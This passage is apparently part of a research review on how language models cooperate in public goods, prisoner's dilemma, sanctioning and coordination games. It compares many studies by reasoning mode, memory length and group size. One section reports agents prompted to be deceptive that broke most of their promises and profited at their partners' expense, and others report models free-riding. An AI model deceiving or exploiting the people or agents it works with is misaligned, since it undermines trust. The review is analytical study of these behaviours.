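| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | 64 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 50 → 10 |

Cooperation was lower with reasoning in all fifteen comparisons, but the size of the drop varied widely. The Claude and Qwen comparisons are the most informative because each tests the same model with and without its reasoning mode. Reasoning lowered contributions by 64 percentage points in Qwen and by 6 in Claude.

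Affonso made the same kind of comparison and found almost no effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8 percent of the time with thinking off and 39.3 percent with it on, and Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 28.5 to 26.5 percent. DeepSeek's R1 cooperated slightly more than V3, at 36.6 percent against 31.0. These figures are averages over ten games in the supplementary table, three of which are public goods games, although Affonso sometimes labels them as prisoner's dilemma rates. Thinking didn't make the models much less cooperative, but in all three pairs the thinking version scored higher in games that test how many steps ahead a player reasons.

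The two studies may be more compatible than they look. Affonso's models wrote some visible reasoning before each choice even with thinking off, so that study tested the effect of adding more. In Li and Shirado's test of GPT-4o, the large drop in cooperation came when the model went from no reasoning to a little.

### Groups that mix the two kinds of model

Li and Shirado tested how reasoning affects a group by putting GPT-4o and o1 agents in groups of four for ten rounds, with 100 runs for each mix of models. The all-GPT-4o groups contributed almost all the time and earned 3,932 points, while the all-o1 groups contributed about 20 percent of the time and earned 740.

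These figures make sense only if they measure the group's gain over keeping everything, since a group that never contributed would still have 4,000 points after ten rounds. Each contribution of 100 points adds 100 to the group's total, so the largest possible gain is also 4,000. The GPT-4o groups achieved 98 percent of that maximum, and the o1 groups achieved less than a fifth.

In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o in the early rounds by free-riding. GPT-4o then behaved like a conditional cooperator and contributed less, which shrank o1's advantage, while o1 contributed slightly more. In groups with two agents of each kind, the contribution rate fell from 57.5 percent to below 50 percent.

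### Letting agents choose whether to face sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also found that reasoning models cooperated less, in a more complicated game adapted from Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach's experiment with people. Seven copies of one model play 15 rounds. In each round, every copy joins either a group whose members can reward and punish one another or a group without these options, then decides how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The program multiplies each group's pot by 1.6 and divides it among that group's members.

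Agents in the sanctioning group have another 20 tokens to spend on sanctions. One token buys either a reward of 1 token or a punishment that removes 3. Counting those extra tokens, each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if all seven contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed.

| Model | Mean contribution, out of 20 | Choices of the sanctioning group, % | Contributions of 5 or less, % | Payoff per round | Runs |
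|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6 | 0 | 46.8 | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9 | 0 | 41.4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5 | 0 | 45.7 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5 | 0 | 48.1 | 5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5 | 29.5 | 37.0 | 1 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100 | 0 | 41.5 | 5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9 | 7.2 | 43.7 | 5 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6 | 51.4 | 43.5 | 1 |
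| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0 | 69.3 | 39.8 | 5 |

All four models without built-in reasoning contributed more than any of the reasoning models. Llama-3.3-70B slightly exceeded the human average of 18.3 tokens. Its agents nearly always gathered in one group of seven, where the MPCR is only 0.23 and the temptation to free-ride is the strongest possible in this game. The o1-mini agents' contributions fell towards zero, even though their temptation to free-ride was never stronger than that.

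Models also favoured rewards over punishments, unlike people. The human participants punished 1.66 times for every reward, while the models punished between 0 and 0.88 times. Rewarding is better for the group's earnings, because a reward only moves a token from one agent to another, whereas a punishment removes 4 tokens from the group. GPT-4o never punished and earned the most, although it contributed less than GPT-4o-mini, which punished once for every two rewards. At high reasoning effort, o3-mini punished almost as often as it rewarded and earned less than it would have if every agent had free-ridden.

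The o3-mini results count against a simple link between reasoning and selfishness. Users can set this model's reasoning effort to low, medium or high, and its average contribution rose with each increase. The low and medium averages come from five runs each. The high-effort o3-mini and o1-preview figures each come from a single run, because more runs would have cost too much. The seven agents in a run influence one another, so they are not independent observations.

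Llama's first place does not hold in other studies either. In Affonso's ten games, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated only 19.9 percent of the time, and more often after its partner defected than after its partner cooperated.

### Does reasoning simply find the selfish answer?

One explanation is that reasoning makes a model more likely to notice that keeping the money is the dominant strategy in a public goods game. The agents' stated reasons give this some support. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o sort these reasons by type. Agents whose cooperation collapsed cited Nash equilibrium 32 percentage points more often than agents whose cooperation grew, and used cooperative arguments 63 points less often. But an agent's stated reasons may justify its choice without having caused it.

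Li and Shirado's other games are harder to reconcile with this explanation. It takes little reasoning to see that a selfish player gives nothing in the dictator game, yet o1 gave away 42 percent of its points and R1 gave 28 percent. In a punishment game, the model watched one player take points from another and could give up 6 points to penalise the taker. R1 did so in all 100 trials, although it contributed in none of its 100 public goods games. An earlier version of the paper also reports that o1 contributed somewhat more when everyone started with more points, even though a contributor always loses half the stake.

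A second explanation is differences in training, since o1 and GPT-4o differ in more than their use of reasoning. These differences cannot explain why cooperation fell in GPT-4o when only the prompt changed, or in Qwen3 when only the reasoning mode changed. They could explain why reasoning affects Qwen so much more than Claude. Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback may make quick answers cooperative, and that reasoning techniques may carry over a competitive approach from games such as poker, but they did not test this.

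The model may also be filling in a missing goal, since neither team's prompts stated one. In one of Li and Shirado's trials, GPT-4o began its five steps by clarifying the objective and ended with "maximizing self-interest", an aim that was not in the prompt. An o1-mini agent likewise wrote that contributing nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff". A longer chain of thought gives a model more opportunity to adopt and follow such a goal. Researchers could check this by telling models to maximise the group's total and then varying the amount of reasoning. If reasoning only helps a model pursue whatever goal it has, more reasoning should then raise contributions.

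Finally, reasoning may help a model recognise a textbook game and recall the textbook answer. This would fit R1's odd mixture of choices, because economics texts use the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game to show why selfish players defect, but use the dictator game to discuss fairness. R1's 28 percent in the dictator game is within the 20 to 30 percent that Affonso gives as typical of people. However, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that o1-mini still stopped cooperating when they rewrote their game as a story. A model may still recognise the game from its payoffs, so this result weakens the explanation but does not rule it out.

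### What newer models do

In later work, Tewolde and colleagues found near-universal defection in recent models, with or without reasoning. This undermines the idea that models give spontaneously and become greedy only when they reason. Reasoning can hardly reduce cooperation in models that already defect without it.

Newer reasoning models can still cooperate when they meet the same partner repeatedly. De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* that Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated between 52 and 57 percent of the time in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma. The models cooperated 91 percent of the time with a program that rewarded cooperation and forgave defection, but 18 percent of the time with one designed to exploit them.

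De Melo's team also used a harmony game, in which a player earns more by cooperating, whatever the partner does. Three older models without reasoning cooperated only about 60 percent of the time, often because they tried to match their partner. The newer models always cooperated, so they were better at following incentives. In repeated play, following incentives included keeping a generous partner cooperative.

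In the last round of the prisoner's dilemma, against generous partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated, GPT-5.2 always defected, and Gemini 3's choice depended on the partner's reputation. All three are reasoning models, so reasoning does not by itself determine whether a model defects when its partner can no longer retaliate.

The comparison between generations does not isolate the effect of reasoning. De Melo and colleagues point out that the newer models also differ in size and training. They also had to explain every decision, whereas the older models mostly did not.

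The models in these studies, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, have all been superseded. The evidence that reasoning models make a group do worse comes from OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini families, which are older still. Neither de Melo and colleagues nor Affonso tested their strongest models in groups with one another. Affonso's frontier models played only against programmed strategies, with one run for each combination.

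### When agents remember more

A longer record of past rounds can reduce cooperation too. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven open-weight models play four games and varied how many past rounds each prompt showed, from none to 80. They ran each setting three times, with games lasting up to 500 rounds. They instructed agents to aim for long-term rewards and told them that another round was very likely, so even a selfish agent had a reason to cooperate.

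In the three-player public goods game, cooperation was usually lowest when agents saw no history and high when they saw only a couple of rounds. It then fell in five of the seven models as the history grew longer.

| Model | No history, % cooperating | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 8 | 74 | 75 | 53 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 | 44 | 20 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0 | 75 | 23 | 4 |
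| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 4 | 83 | 63 | 46 |
| Mistral-7B | 66 | 75 | 60 | 50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 11 | 99 | 98 | 98 |

Across all four games, longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. Cooperation held up best in the prisoner's dilemma, where five models cooperated fully or almost fully whether they saw 2 rounds or 80. It was less stable in the trust game, in which one player sends money and relies on the other to return some. Gemma's cooperation rate in that game fell from 51 percent with 2 rounds of history to 10 percent with 80.

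Liu and colleagues propose that old defections stay in the prompt and draw the model's attention away from the benefits of future cooperation. To separate the content of the record from its length, they kept 80 rounds in the trust game prompt but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so prompt length cannot be the main cause. A sensible conditional cooperator would also cooperate more here, because such a record is good reason to trust a partner.

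Mixed groups provide better evidence that long memory itself does harm. When three copies of GPT-OSS-20B played the public goods game together, the one that saw 2 rounds of history cooperated 33 percentage points more often than the two that saw 80. The long-memory agents' behaviour looks more like a failure to forgive than like free-riding on generous partners. Yet as histories grew, words expressing suspicion did not become much more common in the agents' reasoning, while words about trust and cooperation became rarer.

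Liu and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rate in that game rose from 50 to nearly 100 percent, and it also rose in the other three games. They chose the examples for their reasoning style, regardless of the final choice, but 98 percent ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead.

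Liu and colleagues found that cooperation generally fell less as the history grew when agents answered without written reasoning, which suggests that reasoning strengthens the effect of longer memory. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.3-70B with 80 rounds of history cooperated 100 percent of the time without reasoning and 6.9 percent with it. Those figures come from the game with the largest gap for that model, so they greatly overstate the typical effect. In the public goods game, the same model cooperated fully with 80 rounds of history even with reasoning.

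## Does cooperation between two players survive in a group?

Most models tested both in pairs and in groups cooperate less in groups, though a few cooperate just as much. However, the two settings usually differ in more than group size, and theory does not imply that cooperation must fail in larger groups. Whether it survives depends largely on how the payoffs change as players join, how often players make mistakes, and whether the group can withhold the benefits of cooperation from a free-rider.

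### The two-player record

*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 in 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against a program that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people typically do, and were especially forgiving when the program defected less than 30 percent of the time. Llama 3 mostly defected unless the program always cooperated.

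The nice models may not have played well. All the models were prompted to earn as many points as possible in the long run, and the program's moves never depended on the model's, so defecting in every round would have earned the most. A model could not infer this at the start, but it had 100 rounds of evidence, and Llama 3 came closest to following the prompt. Misunderstanding the game probably does not explain the other two models' play, because Fontana and colleagues quizzed the models on the rules, past moves and scores, and accuracy was mostly between 80 and 100 percent.

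All three models are long out of date. The newer models Affonso tested varied so widely in the prisoner's dilemma that "nicer than humans" no longer describes language models in general.

*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader comparison with people. It tested three small open-weight models on 121 two-player games that more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona had played. Each game lasted one round. Mutual cooperation always paid 10 points and mutual defection 5, while the other two payoffs varied, so the set included prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and games in which cooperating is the selfish choice. Llama 3.1 8B's cooperation rates correlated with people's at 0.89. Qwen2.5 7B instead followed the Nash equilibrium, with a correlation of 0.93, and Mistral 7B resembled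 neither.

Llama's cooperation looked almost random when the researchers asked only for the label of its choice. It resembled people's cooperation after they led the model through reasoning steps and used Qwen to filter out replies with faulty logic.

The resemblance to human play also did not last in a repeated group game. In Bin Tareaf's SILICA tests, the same Llama model started close to the human average but ended up contributing almost everything, whereas people's contributions decline. The Barcelona games lasted only one round, so repetition could explain the difference between the two studies just as well as the larger group could.

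People do not seem much less cooperative in groups than in pairs. Affonso cites meta-analyses that put average cooperation at about 37 percent in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and average contributions at 37.7 percent of the endowment in public goods games. These averages cover many different payoffs, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to expect cooperation to fall sharply when a third player joins.

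### Why groups are different

In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who responds to defection by no longer cooperating hurts only the partner who defected. In a public goods game, the same response hurts every other player. If a player in the four-player, 20-point game reacts to a free-rider by keeping all 20 points, each of the other three loses 8 points, including the two who did nothing wrong. Those two may then stop contributing as well, especially if they see only the group's total and cannot tell who stopped contributing first.

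Players in a group can still use this threat to keep one another contributing. Suppose everyone contributes all 20 points until somebody fails to, after which nobody contributes again. Let *C* be a player's payoff per round while everyone contributes, and *D* the payoff in the round when that player alone keeps everything. Let δ be the probability that another round follows. A loyal player earns *C* in every round, while a defector earns *D* once and 20 in every later round. The threat deters a selfish player if

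*C* / (1 − δ) ≥ *D* + 20δ / (1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (*D* − *C*) / (*D* − 20).

With four players and an MPCR of 0.4, *C* is 32 and *D* is 44. The probability of another round must therefore be at least 12/24, or 0.50. The table applies the same calculation to other group sizes.

| Players | Multiplier | MPCR | Payoff if all contribute | Payoff from defecting alone | Continuation probability needed |
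|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 32 | 36 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 32 | 44 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 32 | 48 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 64 | 76 | 0.21 |

If the multiplier stays at 1.6, going from four players to eight makes cooperation slightly harder to sustain. The required probability keeps rising as more players join, but it never exceeds 0.625. If the MPCR stays at 0.4, cooperation becomes much easier to sustain in the group of eight, because a defector has more to lose when everyone stops contributing. The effect of group size therefore depends on whether the multiplier or the MPCR is held fixed. A common version of the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, requires a probability of 0.50, the same as the four-player public goods game.

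Models do not necessarily take advantage of such threats. In Teo's open-ended version of the four-player game, the chance of another round was well above the 50 percent needed for the threat to work, yet even the largest model contributed well short of the full amount.

Mistakes do become a bigger problem as the group grows. If each player has a 5 percent chance of accidentally failing to contribute in each round, the probability that nobody slips is 0.95², or about 0.90, for two players and 0.95⁸, or about 0.66, for eight. On average, the first slip comes after about ten rounds in the pair and three in the group of eight. If players respond to any slip by defecting permanently, cooperation then ends for good, so larger groups need more forgiving rules, such as contributing as long as most of the others do. But a forgiving rule also makes it easier for a deliberate free-rider to pass as someone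 who slipped.

### From two players to three or four

*The Memory Curse* comes closest to a direct comparison. Liu and colleagues had the same seven models play a two-player prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game under one protocol. The table shows how often the models cooperated when they could see the last 2 or the last 80 rounds.

| Model | Two players, 2 rounds visible, % | Three players, 2 rounds visible, % | Two players, 80 rounds visible, % | Three players, 80 rounds visible, % |
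|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 100 | 74 | 100 | 53 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92 | 44 | 21 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 75 | 100 | 4 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100 | 83 | 100 | 46 |
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 75 | 85 | 50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100 | 99 | 100 | 98 |

Five of the seven models cooperated much less with two partners than with one. With 80 rounds visible, the models' average cooperation rate was 87 percent in the two-player game and 51 percent in the three-player game. GPT-OSS-120B changed the most. It always cooperated with one partner and almost never with two, a drop that testing only pairs would have missed. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B cooperated almost as much with two partners as with one.

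The payoffs changed along with the number of players. Full cooperation doubles the players' earnings in this prisoner's dilemma but raises them by only half in the public goods game, so some of the drop in cooperation may reflect a smaller reward for cooperating. Discounting of future rounds is not a good explanation, because sustaining cooperation in the three-player game requires only a 50 percent chance of another round, and the prompt put that chance at 99 percent.

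*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* describes the opposite design, with the group fixed at three players and the incentive varied. Each player kept or contributed 10 points, in a game with ten announced rounds and a multiplier of 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9. Each contribution therefore left the player 6.3, 3.3 or 0.3 points worse off. The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, with six to ten runs each.

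All three contributed more often when the multiplier was higher. Their contribution rates generally started at around 40 to 60 percent and then fell, which is closer to the human pattern than the flat or rising contributions of SILICA's small models. The decline was steeper in Vietnamese than in English, although the rules were the same. The opening average may partly reflect the mix of personas, since agents with a selfish persona contributed at most about 2 percent of the time.

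This sensitivity to incentives matters for any study that adds players while keeping the multiplier fixed, since doing so also makes contributing more expensive.

### When one member of the group lies

Messages between players can have opposite effects in pairs and groups. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had copies of Gemma-3-12B play a two-player prisoner's dilemma and a four-player public goods game, with and without messages. Each agent had a private persona. Neutral agents pursued their own payoff, benevolent agents avoided exploiting others, and deceptive agents misled others for their own gain. The games lasted 30 rounds, and the program reversed 10 percent of the agents' choices at random.

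Messages helped honest pairs recover from these errors. After both players defected, a neutral agent cooperated again 22 percent of the time with messages and 9 percent without. A deceptive agent broke 84 percent of its promises to cooperate, but its partner could respond by defecting too, and both ended up with low payoffs.

Cooperation was already fragile between two players. Benevolent agents chose to cooperate in only 28 percent of rounds without messages and 33 percent with them, whereas the same Gemma model always cooperated in Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma. Random errors are one likely reason. Other differences include the deceptive partners and the chance of another round stated in the prompt, which was 70 percent instead of 99.

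In the four-player game, each agent either harvested apples for itself or cleaned up pollution, which earned nothing but kept the apples growing for everyone. At least two agents had to clean in a typical round to keep up with the pollution. A lone liar earned much more when agents could send messages, as these payoffs per round show.

| Group | Messages | Deceptive agent | Each other agent | Whole group |
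|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 deceptive, 3 benevolent | No | 3.76 | 2.14 | 10.18 |
| 1 deceptive, 3 benevolent | Yes | 7.13 | 1.38 | 11.27 |
| 1 deceptive, 3 neutral | No | 3.92 | 2.03 | 10.01 |
| 1 deceptive, 3 neutral | Yes | 7.87 | 1.21 | 11.50 |

In 43 percent of the rounds in which the deceptive agent harvested, it had promised to clean. The other agents cleaned more often when they could exchange messages, and the deceptive agent took most of the extra apples. The group's total earnings rose, so an evaluation based only on the total would have counted the messages as an improvement.

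Tirapongprasert and colleagues argue that lying benefits an agent in the group because the other members cannot exclude it from the harvest. This is consistent with how punishment works in public goods games, but their experiment does not isolate this cause. The four-player game also requires agents to take turns cleaning, its pollution builds up over time, and everyone sees every message. Errors were also more disruptive in the larger group. If each player has a 10 percent error rate, the probability of a round without errors is 0.81 with two players and 0.66 with four. A two-player version of the cleaning game would show how much of the effect comes from the group.

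### Groups of up to 256

Asking a model for a decision in every round becomes expensive in large groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore had each model describe a strategy in words and then write it as a program, which played all 20 rounds. Half of the prompts asked for a collective attitude, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and half for a selfish one. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies per attitude for each of three games.

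The first game was a public goods game with a multiplier of 2. In the second, everyone received 2 units if at least half of the group contributed 1 unit each. The third involved a shared resource that could run out, similar to the problem in GovSim, an earlier simulation of agents managing a common resource. In all three, players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

The models produced different strategies from the same collective prompts. Willis and colleagues compared the strategies by running each one against every possible history of a four-player, seven-round game. In the public goods game, Claude's and GPT's collective strategies were closest to a rule of cooperating if at least one other player had cooperated in the previous round. Gemini's were closest to a rule of cooperating only if all three others had. One accidental defection would break cooperation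 under the stricter rule but not under the other.

Willis and colleagues then mixed each model's collective and selfish strategies in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. In the public goods game, earnings in Claude's and GPT's groups dropped sharply when only about 40 percent of the strategies were collective. Gemini's groups held up better because even its selfish strategies often contributed. In the shared-resource game, Claude's and GPT's fully collective groups did well at every size. Gemini's did well with four members but achieved only half of the possible gain with 64, so a model's success in a small group does not guarantee success in a large one.

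A third analysis simulated 512 users, each of whom chose a model and an attitude for their agent. Over 2,000 generations, users compared their earnings with others' and tended to copy the more successful choices. The table shows how these simulations ended. Welfare is 0 percent at the group's lowest possible total payoff and 100 percent at the highest.

| Game | Players per group | Users with a collective attitude, % | Welfare, % |
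|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40 | 65 |
| Public goods | 64 | 11 | 4 |
| Threshold | 4 | 18 | 57 |
| Threshold | 64 | 9 | 23 |
| Shared resource | 4 | 56 | 91 |
| Shared resource | 64 | 19 | 15 |

Willis and colleagues suggest that cooperation survives more easily in small groups because some of them contain only collective agents by chance. If half of all users choose a collective attitude, this happens in one in 16 randomly formed groups of four. Such groups can do so well that other users copy them. A randomly formed group of 64 almost never contains only collective agents, so its collective agents nearly always share their gains with selfish ones. The results depended on how strongly earnings influenced copying, but cooperation remained at greater risk in larger groups under the other settings they tried.

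In the public goods game, the incentive to contribute weakened as groups grew. The multiplier stayed at 2, so the marginal per capita return (MPCR) fell from 0.5 in groups of four to 0.03 in groups of 64. A player therefore lost 0.5 units on each unit contributed in the small groups and 0.97 in the large ones. The near-total collapse of welfare reflects both the larger group size and this much weaker incentive.

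The threshold game comes closer to varying group size alone, since the cost of contributing, the reward and the required share of contributors all stay the same. Welfare still fell from 57 to 23 percent. The chance that a single player's contribution decides the outcome does change with group size. If each of the others contributes with probability one half, that chance is about 38 percent in a group of four and 10 percent in a group of 64. This drop is itself an effect of being in a larger group, so the threshold game is the best evidence here that size itself makes cooperation harder. However, the evidence applies to strategies competing for imitators, and the programs could not be rewritten during a game.

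Larger groups can also do worse for reasons unrelated to selfishness. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), people and models played a guessing game in which they received feedback only about the group as a whole. Both did worse in larger groups, and the effect was often stronger for the models. Some people, more often in larger groups, kept the same guess for a whole game, which left fewer players who needed to adjust. No model did this, and many models were still changing their guesses when the group was close to the answer.

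### When the group must reach a target

Many group problems involve a target, which can make contributing worthwhile even for a selfish player. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied such a game in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group collects 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys all remaining savings with a known probability.

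An equal split costs each player 20 units. If the other five pay their shares, a player who also pays keeps 20 units for certain. A player who pays nothing keeps 40 units, but only if the catastrophe does not happen. Paying therefore has the higher expected payoff when the risk is above 50 percent. Below that, the group is also better off on average if nobody contributes.

Huynh and colleagues tested five commercial models, each in groups of six copies, at 11 levels of risk from 0 to 100 percent. A group that made the best choice at every level would average 25.5 units per player.

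| Model | Mean contribution at zero risk, out of 40 | Groups reaching the target, % | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98 | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2 | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100 | 5.0 |

All of the models except Grok contributed roughly an equal share at every risk above zero. People respond much more to the level of risk. In the original human experiment, half of the groups reached the target when the risk was 90 percent, and none did when it was 10 percent.

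Four of the models contributed even when there was no risk. Caution and generosity can't explain this, because the contributions helped nobody. The original prompt gave the models no goal. When the researchers used neutral wording and told the models to consider only their own final payoff, mean contributions at zero risk fell to 0.3 units for Claude and 1.4 for Gemini, but Grok still contributed 36.7. In separate questions, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly identified the more profitable choice at different levels of risk, yet they still contributed about the same amount. Much of the apparent cooperation therefore looks like a habit of contributing an equal share.

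Six copies of Gemini contributed exactly what the group needed and always met the target, but when one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, only 11 of 30 groups succeeded. Qwen typically contributed 2 units a round and then nothing in the last round, which was enough to leave the group short. Groups made up mostly of Claude or Grok could make up the shortfall because they contributed more than necessary. The extra contributions are wasted in a group of copies that all contribute their share, but they give a mixed group a margin for error.

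The models adjusted to their partners in some ways. In groups with five Grok agents, GPT contributed only 10.5 units, about half of an equal share, and left Grok to contribute the rest. Qwen responded less sensibly to programmed partners. With five partners who never contributed, it could not have reached the target alone, but it still gave about 30 of its 40 units. It gave around 12 of those units after it could have told from the record that the group had no chance.

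Huynh and colleagues kept the group size fixed but simulated how models would spread through populations of different sizes if users copied the higher earners. In a population of six, which forms a single group, copying favoured Qwen because it contributed less than its partners. At a 90 percent risk, the group reached the target 47 percent of the time with copying, compared with 76 percent if users picked a model at random. In a population of 30, with groups of six drawn at random, copying favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. This shift from Qwen to Gemini appeared in populations as small as seven or eight agents.

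Larger populations helped cooperation in the simulation by Huynh and colleagues, while larger groups hurt it in the one by Willis and colleagues. The two results are compatible because Huynh and colleagues kept the groups at six as the population grew, and Willis and colleagues kept the population at 512 as the groups grew. A low contributor always earns more than the other members of its own group, but in a larger population, users can also copy agents from other groups that did better.

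## Can models coordinate when several outcomes are stable?

Models coordinate well when they only have to make the same choice and one option stands out to all of them. They often fail when success depends on taking turns or choosing differently. In games where joint effort is risky, results range from perfect coordination to almost none, depending on the model. Much of this pattern arises because copies of one model share tendencies that help them make the same choice but make it harder for them to choose differently.

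### Taking turns

In Battle of the Sexes, two players want to meet but prefer different events, so a fair solution over repeated rounds is to take turns. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 did not take turns, although it did well in other games. The study tested GPT-4 and four other models, all long out of date, in many kinds of two-player game, each lasting ten rounds. It scored each player by dividing its points by the most it could have earned if its partner had always played in its favour. GPT-4 scored 0.87 in the prisoner's dilemma family and 0.80 in the family that includes Battle of the Sexes.

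The gap between these scores exaggerates GPT-4's difficulty with coordination. In the team's Battle of the Sexes, a player gets 10 points for meeting at its own favourite event and 7 for meeting at its partner's, so two players who take turns perfectly score only 0.85 each. Doing well in the prisoner's dilemma had little to do with cooperation. When a program defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 cooperated with it again only if the researchers had told it that players sometimes make mistakes.

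People often settle into turn-taking in Battle of the Sexes, so Akata and colleagues tested GPT-4 against a program that alternated between the two events, starting with GPT-4's favourite. GPT-4 chose its favourite in all ten rounds. It matched the program's choice in five and earned 50 points. Alternating with the program would have earned it 85. New labels, payoffs and cover stories did not change this behaviour.

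GPT-4 could recognise the pattern. When the researchers asked it to predict the program's next move, it answered correctly from the fifth round on, or from the third when it watched the game as an outsider. They therefore tried a prompt, called social chain-of-thought, that had GPT-4 predict the other player's move and then use that prediction to choose its own. With this prompt, GPT-4 began alternating in the fifth round and matched the program's choice in eight rounds out of ten, which works out at 71 points.

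The prompt was less reliable than this result suggests. When GPT-4 played second, the predicting version coordinated with the alternating program in three rounds, compared with five for the plain version. Each figure comes from a single ten-round game with the model's randomness set to zero, so neither is precise.

Predicting a partner's move also does not make the outcome fair. When a plain copy of GPT-4 played first and a predicting copy second, they met in every round, always at the plain copy's favourite event. The plain copy earned 100 points and the predicting copy 70. Two predicting copies also met in every round, always at the first player's favourite. The prediction prompt seems to make GPT-4 give way to a stubborn partner, so the players coordinate without taking turns.

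Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play against GPT-4 with or without the prediction prompt. In Battle of the Sexes, people coordinated more often with the prompted version and earned more. In the prisoner's dilemma, the prompt slightly increased mutual cooperation but left people's scores about the same. The prompt does not mention the partner's interests, so a model can become a better partner without being asked to care about others.

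### Choosing the obvious option

Players who meet only once and cannot talk can still match if one option stands out to both of them. The economist Thomas Schelling called such options focal points. For example, two people trying to name the same number between 1 and 100 often choose 1, 50 or 100, whereas two random choices would match 1 percent of the time.

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave models 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One version of the instructions told respondents simply to pick an option, another to guess a partner's choice, and a third to coordinate with a partner. The score is the probability that two randomly chosen respondents agree, multiplied by the number of options, so random answers score 1 and complete agreement on a five-option question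 scores 5.

| Questions and respondents | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, people | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Amsterdam, Llama models | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| Amsterdam, Qwen models | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, people | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Nottingham, Llama models | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| Nottingham, Qwen models | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

The models agreed about as often as people or more often, mostly because they gave similar answers even when they weren't asked to coordinate. When the task changed from picking to coordinating, the models' scores rose by only 0.15 to 0.29, compared with 0.73 for people in Amsterdam and 0.98 for people in Nottingham. People set aside their own tastes to find a common answer, whereas closely related models start with much the same tastes. Each model row combines two or three versions from one family, so its respondents are far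 more alike than a group of strangers.

Agreement is harder among models from different families. When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three families, people clearly did better than the models on the Nottingham questions. The paper also says that people did better on these questions than models from a single family, but its figures in the table above show the Llama models ahead of people.

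On some questions, the models did not favour the answer that seemed obvious to people. One question offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing as a prize. People who had to coordinate overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33, while the models leaned towards chocolate and scored 2.71. Asked to choose among five years, people favoured 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime number. On a question about places in North America, people chose Florida, while the models tended to choose the first place listed, which works only if the partner sees the list in the same order.

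More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort, wrote longer justifications at higher settings but often still chose the first option. A model cannot work out which option is obvious by reasoning longer if it has no good evidence about what its partner finds obvious.

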